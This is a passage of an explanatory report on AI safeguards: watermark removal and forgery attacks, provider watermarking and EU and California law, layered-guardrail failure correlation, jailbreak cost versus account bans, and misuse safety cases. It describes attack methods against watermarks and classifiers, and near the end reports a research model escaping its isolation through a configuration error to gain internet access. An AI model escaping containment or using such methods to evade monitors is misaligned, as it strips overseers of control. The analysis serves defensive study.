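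### Removing watermarks from images

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their random walk on two image watermarks. At each step, an image model repainted a small random square, and a second model checked that the picture still looked good. They repeated this until they had made 100 acceptable changes.

| Watermark | How often an unmarked image would score as high, before the attack | After the attack |
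|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature, trained into the image generator | 6 in a million | 6% |
| Invisible Watermark, a standard mark for Stable Diffusion | 18 in a million | 21% |

GPT-4 slightly preferred the original images to the repainted ones. No usable detector could have a threshold low enough to catch images with scores this low. But the repainting model was only a little weaker than the models that made the images, so Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary. An attacker with such a model could often generate a new picture instead. Removal is more useful to someone who needs to keep a particular image, such as a fake photograph that is already circulating, but repainting it square by square may alter the details that matter.

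These are also open schemes from 2021 and 2023, so the results don't show how well current commercial watermarks resist removal. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Google's detectors for images and audio return only a yes-or-no answer. An outside tester can count how many edited images the detector still recognises, but can't measure how close the others came to being recognised. This also makes it harder for attackers to see whether each edit is weakening the watermark.

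### Forging a watermark

An attacker can also put a watermark where it doesn't belong. A forger could write instructions for a crime and make them look like the output of a particular company's model. A politician embarrassed by a genuine leaked email could circulate a slightly reworded copy that carries a watermark, then dismiss the leak as AI-generated. Because forgery is possible, a provider whose model did write something harmful can claim that somebody faked the watermark. If a watermark encodes a customer's identity, a forger could frame that customer.

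Forging a watermark normally takes more skill than removing one, because a forger has to reproduce the pattern rather than just disturb it. Jovanović and colleagues collected a watermarked model's answers to 30,000 queries, estimated which words the watermark favours in which contexts, and had another model write new text with those preferences. They counted an attempt as successful if GPT-4 rated the text highly and a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 identified it as watermarked.

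| Watermark | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Two older green-list schemes | Over 80% |
| Green list seeded with more tokens | 15% |
| The same, with a tournament | 9% |
| Full SynthID-Text | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text, after 90,000 queries | 15% |

The last drop, from 9% to 4%, came from SynthID-Text's rule of switching off the watermark when a context repeats, which gives the forger less to learn from. Tripling the number of queries cancelled out both this gain and the tournament's. A different detector, trained on the model's own writing, brought the rate back down to 5%.

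Even a 15% success rate may be enough for a forger who needs only one convincing document. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give about an 80% chance of at least one success. But without access to the detector, the forger can't tell which attempts worked.

Jovanović and colleagues analysed 2,000 attempts at this kind of forgery and found that a statistical test could also distinguish forged text from genuinely watermarked text, given enough text. But their attack was built for older schemes, and they did not adapt it to SynthID-Text. Others are working on attacks that adapt, as in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), so 15% shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

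The politician could more simply ask the watermarked model to reword the email. The resulting watermark would be genuine, so no test for forged watermarks would flag it. The best defence is a reliably dated copy of the original email.

### What the repairs gain and cost

Google's choice of four seeding tokens favours resistance to forgery over resistance to paraphrasing. That is defensible if a false attribution does more harm than a missed one, but it leaves the watermark weak against anyone who paraphrases the text to hide its origin.

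Han and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text with the meaning-based scheme that Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, that part of the signal should survive. On paraphrased text, SynGuard wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked texts instead of 23%, while catching about the same share of marked ones. After translation through Chinese, it wrongly flagged 7% instead of 22.5%, but still caught only 68% of marked texts. It also took about twice as long to run (12.9 seconds per iteration, compared with 6.1), which would matter to a provider with a billion users.

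Han and colleagues' proof that SynGuard's mark survives any rewriting that preserves meaning assumes that the meaning-based score barely changes, but the translation results suggest that this assumption often fails. Zhang and colleagues' attacker is also free to change the meaning. Of the three watermarks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, the meaning-based one was the easiest to remove by rewriting sentences.

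Golowich and Moitra (2024) seek watermarks that are undetectable without the key and survive when an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces up to a fixed share of the tokens. Such watermarks wouldn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because an attacker limited to that share can't complete the random walk. The guarantee wouldn't cover a real attacker who edits more than that.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) describes an earlier watermarking scheme that tolerates edits but gives less varied answers and needs slow detection. The paper proposes two new designs, a practical one that fixes both problems and a theoretical one that is provably undetectable.

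A watermark that a paraphraser can remove still has uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it to keep AI-generated text out of training data, since most of that text comes from people who aren't trying to hide anything. It can also catch careless users, such as a student who pastes in an answer unchanged.

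## Watermarks in public use

Even a watermark that catches only careless users can be useful if companies apply it widely and people can check for it. Google was the first to watermark a major chatbot's text, and it began by testing whether the watermark made users like the answers less.

### The trial on Gemini

Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a model watermarked with SynthID-Text and an equal number to an unwatermarked version. They compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and chance could easily explain both differences.

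Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the sample is smaller than the number of responses, because the rates are shares of the ratings given and many responses get no rating. If users rated one response in 100 and 80% of the ratings were positive, each version would have about 100,000 ratings, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.35 percentage points. That would still be small enough to rule out any large loss of quality.

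Ratings can also miss small factual errors and other faults that users don't notice. Google therefore asked raters to compare a small model's answers to 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark slowed a model of that size by 0.57%.

The trial measured text quality. Google did not use it to look for watermarked text in circulation or to count the fakes that the watermark exposed.

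Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran the trial itself and published only the totals. They tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. Adding the watermark changed the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. On programming tasks, one model's correctness fell by three percentage points and the other's didn't measurably change, but the detector did little better than chance at finding the watermark in code. For tracing exploit code, the poor detection is a bigger problem than the drop in correctness.

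### Who marks what

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed a text watermark for Google but none for OpenAI or Anthropic. A year later, all three had one. The table is based mainly on the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

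| Provider | Text | Images | Audio and video | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Watermark in Gemini | SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark | Images and video: anyone, through Gemini. Text: approved users |
| OpenAI | Watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, optional for API customers | SynthID watermark and Content Credentials | Audio: SynthID watermark. Video: Content Credentials and visible marks in Sora | Images, audio and PDFs: anyone. Text: approved researchers and organisations |
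| Anthropic | Watermark in Claude's output worldwide | Content Credentials on supported files | – | Files: anyone. Text: eligible organisations |

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company has also added the watermark to older models, though some may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the default settings for choosing words.

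OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October 2026, it announced that it would watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and it let API customers anywhere switch the watermark on for some models. The API option helps companies that want to label their output, but it does almost nothing against deliberate misuse through the API, since someone writing propaganda has no reason to switch it on.

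OpenAI says its text watermark, textGrain, matched or outperformed the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text. It gave no figures for the comparison, and Google and Meta had each found their own scheme the easiest to detect. OpenAI did publish some detection rates, which are reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

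Meta belongs to the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind Content Credentials. But in March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Meta didn't seem to be adding these credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI uses a different metadata field to record that an image is AI-generated.

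### Who can run the detectors

The three companies don't share a text detector. Each watermark has its own key, so Anthropic can't tell whether another company's model wrote a text. A newspaper checking an anonymous document would need access to all three companies' detectors.

Access to detectors is also limited. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI decides on each application separately. If the thief from the first section posted Claude's analysis on a forum, the police could ask to use Anthropic's detector, but the forum's owner probably couldn't.

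OpenAI says it keeps the text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A school using the detector for discipline should therefore use a much stricter threshold than a researcher studying trends.

Images are easier to check, because anyone can upload one to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to answer, so a user could mistake the model's guess for a detected watermark. Google had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time it announced this feature.

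OpenAI and Google both use SynthID for images, but OpenAI's public page for checking files reports only signals from OpenAI's own tools. Content Credentials come closest to a shared system, because any software that supports the standard can read them. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that Gemini now reads them.

Outsiders also have to trust what the companies say about privacy. Anthropic says that its watermark can't identify a user or an organisation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by finding the matching key, and that no outside test could reveal this. Such a system would help trace misuse, but it would also let the provider identify an anonymous whistleblower who had used the model to polish a letter. Nemecek and colleagues want accredited auditors to inspect how providers manage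 their keys, which seems the only way to verify what providers say about privacy.

### What the law requires

Much of this marking is a response to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that a later regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. That extension has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

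The law doesn't require watermarks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, explain that providers may also use metadata, logs or fingerprints, which are identifiers calculated from the content itself. The methods providers use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Text detectors that each recognise only one company's models are hard to reconcile with the interoperability requirement.

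Under a separate duty, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic, must tell people that it is artificial. For text, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains, the duty generally covers only published material that informs the public about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A news site that meets these conditions can therefore publish a watermarked article without telling its readers that a model wrote it.

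The European Commission's AI Office has also issued a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations have signed it, but by Indicator's count only 82 signed the section that commits them to build a detector. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Even at 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector misses about one in five watermarked passages on a subject that favours detection.

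California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, after legislators postponed it from January. It requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a detection tool, but it covers only images, audio and video, not text. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for those labels.

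Soon after the California law took effect, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies large enough for the law to cover. It found detectors for six of them and fooled all but one. This shows that the tools make mistakes but not how often, since a detector counts as fooled after a single mistake.

### How many labels reach viewers

A viewer sees a label only if the generator marks the image, the mark survives uploading, and the platform reads it and displays a notice. Researchers have tested the first and last of these steps.

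Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labels in four (8%). They counted a deepfake label only if it was part of the image, because a notice elsewhere in an app disappears when someone shares the picture. That is a sensible test of what later viewers will see, but it is stricter than the wording of the law, which doesn't specify a method. The 8% therefore depends partly on how the researchers read the law.

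Indicator tested the platforms in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

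For a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Results varied by generator, platform and upload device. IPTC adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, while Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The OpenAI results show that the technology can work on a live platform, so much of the failure comes from companies not adding compatible marks or not reading the ones they receive.

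These audits probably overstate how often platforms label AI content in general. All the test files in March came from three large companies that had promised to help identify such content, while ordinary uploads also come from generators that add no marks. Because Indicator posted only AI-generated content, its audits can't show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs as AI-generated.

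### Watermarks in actual disputes

A watermark is most useful when someone makes a fake with a service that watermarks its output and other people can check for the mark. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a fake photograph of the arrest spread widely on social media before WIRED put it through Gemini. Gemini reported a SynthID watermark, which was good evidence that someone had made or edited the image with Google's AI.

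In other cases, people had no watermark to rely on. In May 2026, Indicator reported suspicions that several winners of the Commonwealth Foundation's short story prize had used AI, and warned that the style detectors behind such accusations are unreliable. Finding a watermark in the stories might have supported the suspicions, but finding none wouldn't have cleared the writers. Around the same time, a New York Times reporter found AI-fabricated quotations in Stephen Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. The journalist Kara Swisher, one of the people misquoted, disowned the words attributed to her. Her denial was better evidence than a watermark would have been, because a watermark can't show whether a quotation is false.

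People also mistake unmarked text for watermarked text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025 and suspected covert watermarking. OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training.

After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some users complained that it was too easy to remove, and others that they couldn't avoid it. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The tool's users couldn't tell whether it had removed the watermark because they didn't have access to the detector.

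### Why a missing watermark proves little

AI-generated content can lack a detectable watermark, for example because it is short, has been paraphrased or came from a generator that adds no mark. If OpenAI's public tool finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion about whether its own models made the file.

Suppose that AI wrote half of a large pile of essays, and that 60% of the AI-written ones came from services that add a watermark. Suppose also that a teacher could use a detector for every service, each with OpenAI's 80% detection rate, and that together they wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays. The detectors would catch 48% of the AI-written essays (0.6 × 0.8). Of the essays with no detected watermark, the share written by people would be

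0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.52) ≈ 66%

So a negative result would raise the probability of a human author from 50% to only 66%, or to 52% if the students had edited their essays enough to lower the detection rate to 17%. A positive result would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability of AI involvement to about 98% for unedited essays and 91% for edited ones.

Open-weight generators make the gap hard to close. Some developers of open image models, including Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, have added watermarking to some releases, but people who run these models privately can switch it off, as they can with text watermarks.

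The European law covers only part of this gap. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. A company that builds an image app on an open-weight model must mark the app's output, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt it. But a developer who only publishes the weights has no such duty under Article 50. A person who downloads them to make fakes at home is unlikely to add a watermark voluntarily.

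The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* makes a similar point about commercial services, many of which have little incentive to mark their images. If the large companies mark more of their output, people who want to deceive have more reason to use services that don't. A missing watermark could then become stronger evidence that a person made an ordinary post, but weaker evidence where someone may be trying to deceive.

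## Models of how the three guardrails work together

Companies often justify stacking guardrails by multiplying their miss rates. Suppose a prompt classifier misses 10% of attacks, a reply classifier misses 20%, and either can block an exchange by itself. If they fail independently, the reply classifier also misses 20% of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier, so both miss 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of all attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that the miss rates of all the layers can be multiplied if the layers fail independently. The result can look very safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the failure probability comes to one in ten billion.

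Now suppose that attacks that fool the prompt classifier also fool the reply classifier 80% of the time. Both then miss 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The reply classifier still misses only 20% of all attacks, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers both cases:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

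Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. The reply classifier is still worth having, since it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 8%, but a company that assumed independence would expect 2%.

The multiplication doesn't apply to a simple cascade, which blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, 28% of attacks would get through if the failures were independent and 22% if they were linked as above. Either way, the cascade catches fewer attacks than its better stage would alone.

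### Why layers fail together

Two guard models trained on the same public prompts are likely to miss the same kinds of misuse. A cipher that hides a request from one text classifier will probably hide it from another. Some harmful requests also look so ordinary that almost any detector would pass them, so even detectors that have nothing else in common can fail on the same requests.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text patterns. The others were AI judges, language models that review a proposed action and allow or block it. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

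| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The multiplication rule worked for the patterns and the judge but underestimated the two judges' shared misses almost fivefold. All six pairs of judges tended to miss the same actions, including those that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an Anthropic Claude model. Using a second judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that the two judges' misses will be independent.

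A check's score when tested alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to the full stack of checks. Yang gave the pattern checker extra rules for cloud services, which cut its misses by about 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that the rest of the stack had missed. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of the harmful actions by itself still caught a few that three judges had let through.

However, nobody in Yang's tests was trying to beat the checks. On a set of actions from outside the project, the patterns missed 53% even without an attacker, and someone who knew the patterns could avoid them on purpose. The near-independence of patterns and judges is therefore reassuring about ordinary mistakes but not about a determined attacker.

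Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and old open model, using 100 harmful requests and attackers that adapted to each defence. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But two separate runs of one attack on the unguarded model also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had failures that were clearly more correlated than that. Much of the overlap may therefore come from some requests being easier to get answered, whatever the defence.

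One guard model provided most of the protection in that stack, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. When the researchers tried another kind of attack, the guard model let through 19%. A linear probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attacks. Anthropic trains its probes on known jailbreaks, so they may do better, but a company can't assume that a safeguard that scores well on plain prompts will do as well against attacks.

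Combining the layers' separate results also overestimated how well the full stack would work. Attacks succeeded more often than predicted wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, and the stack refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Every layer that can block by itself adds false alarms, so adding a weak one can make a service worse for honest users while doing little to stop attackers.

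### How screening and monitoring help each other

A prompt screen without monitoring lets an attacker keep trying. If the provider monitors traffic but has no screen, the model might answer the attacker's first request, leaving only one request to examine. The two are much stronger together because the screen forces the attacker to make many attempts, and each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

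Anthropic's red-teamers achieved two serious breaches of its exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, or about one in 113,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each query has a 1% chance of drawing the provider's attention. The chance that *n* queries all go unnoticed is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.7% for 500 queries from one account and about 60% for 50 queries from a fresh account.

An attacker who changes accounts after every 50 queries will usually leave each one before anybody notices. But if the provider can link ten of those accounts to the same person, it can judge all 500 queries together, and the chance that the attacker goes unnoticed falls to 0.7%.

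The price of a new account matters just as much. An attacker who uses each account until the provider closes it makes 100 queries per account on average, and would need about 1,130 accounts to make 113,000. At $5 an account, this costs about $5,650. With the same screen, it costs about $339,000 if the provider checks identities and a convincing false identity costs $300.

The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers shows how bans could make attacks more expensive. Its 660,000 queries cost about $330, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans. At the invented 1% rate, bans would have used up about 6,600 ordinary accounts. Even at $5 each, these would have cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries.

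These calculations assume that every query is a separate attempt with the same chance of success, but real attackers learn as they go. They also don't apply to someone who copies a jailbreak that already works. And the 1% has to be specific to attackers, because if harmless requests drew attention at the same rate, the provider would soon be investigating nearly all of its regular customers.

Monitoring also improves the screen, because the provider can add jailbreaks it finds in its traffic to the screen's training data. A jailbreak that took an attacker weeks to find may then work for only a few days.

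### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do serious harm, while a control case is an argument that safeguards contain a model that could do such harm.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for a hypothetical developer. They include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Their main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from some class of risk above a set threshold. It depends on three others:

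1. The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to large-scale harm.
2. The risk from that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards effective for as long as it offers the assistant.

"Novice" here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the case doesn't cover a well-funded group unless the developer can show that such a group would gain little from the assistant.

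To support the second claim, the developer first gives a red team a list of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and records how many each member gets answered over time. Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned one. A different team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

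The next step turns this effort into risk. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and would make *Q* of them a day with an unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days

where *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. Experts then estimate how many attackers would persist that long. Clymer and colleagues use smooth curves for this, but a simpler invented example has the same logic. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and those who persist for the time needed have a 10% chance of success, while the others have none.

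| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 24 months | 1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 50% | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 9 months | 5% | 0.5 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.4 successes a year, compared with 4.9 for the unguarded one. The developer multiplies the 0.4 by the expected damage from a success and compares the result with its threshold.

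New jailbreaks may appear after release, so the red team keeps testing the safeguards, and the developer promises to fix them or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is rising towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because each attacker still needed a long time to finish.

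The weakest assumption is probably that experts can estimate how long attackers would persist. Very few people have tried to cause harm on this scale, so there is little to base an estimate on, and red-teaming would not reveal a mistake. The result also depends heavily on this estimate. If the share of attackers in the example who persisted for nine months were 20% instead of 5%, there would be 2 successes a year instead of 0.5.

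Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its simplifying assumptions are false. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, although a capable assistant might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. They advise developers to choose values that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

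The argument also works only for slow attacks. The paper acknowledges that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. This is a large gap for cybersecurity, where an attacker can steal data long before a one-month repair deadline.

### OpenAI's safety reviews

OpenAI has adopted the idea of safety cases, but so far mainly for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls them an "aspirational north star" and says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on their most advanced models. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and misbehaviour by the models themselves, so they don't replace a safety case about misuse by customers.

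OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes four layers: the model's own alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend), isolation from other systems, safeguards that block requests or actions, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees use the model in their work and another before public release. OpenAI says it has withheld some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

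In an incident that September, one layer made up for the failure of another, although the incident involved a research model rather than a customer. The model got past its isolation by exploiting a configuration error, which gave it limited internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A calculation that counted the attack as caught would have left out that delay.

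According to the same report, OpenAI also uses AI agents and people to investigate misuse across accounts after release. Linking accounts in this way would defeat the attacker with ten fresh accounts.

### When attackers switch models

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, draw enough attention to get caught, or find a model weak enough to break. FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak ranges from $58 to more than $14,000, so the obvious choice for the attacker is the model that is cheapest to jailbreak. Zhipu moved to models it thought were less guarded, and one of the criminals Talos studied moved to an uncensored model.

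This weakens the case for guardrails but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose attackers in the invented example could reach the same point in six months with an open-weight model, and 15% would persist that long. They would succeed 1.5 times a year, so the safeguards on the leading assistant would prevent 3.5 successes a year (5 − 1.5) instead of 4.5. The safeguards would still keep the assistant's strongest capabilities from most attackers, but this benefit would disappear if the open-weight model became as useful as the assistant.

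The best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, so guardrails mostly delay misuse. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. A few months may be enough to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

Switching also exposes a problem with judging each model separately. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk from an assistant with the risk if nobody had released it. If a dangerous open-weight model is already available, the developer of an equally capable assistant could release it without safeguards and correctly conclude that this added almost no risk, and every later developer could make the same argument.

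Timm and colleagues instead propose a shared minimum standard, built from defences that some companies already use. This would help with the weakest hosted models, where better engineering could make attacks harder, but not with open-weight models that people run privately.

### Why watermarks stand apart

A watermark can't stop a request because people can only test for it after the model has answered. A company therefore can't multiply a watermark's miss rate by those of its screens. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five practices: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and tests before release. Leaving out watermarking makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks, since someone following a model's instructions doesn't need to publish them.

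In the safety case's terms, a watermark does not change how long an attack takes, but it can reduce the damage from a successful attack if the harm depends on people believing the content. For example, a label on a fake photograph may help, as long as viewers see it before they share the picture.

A watermark can also help investigators find the thief's account. If a detector identifies which company's model wrote the forum post, that company can search its logs for the text. This works only if the company still has the text, so a thief whose account falls under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule could avoid being traced this way by waiting a month before posting.
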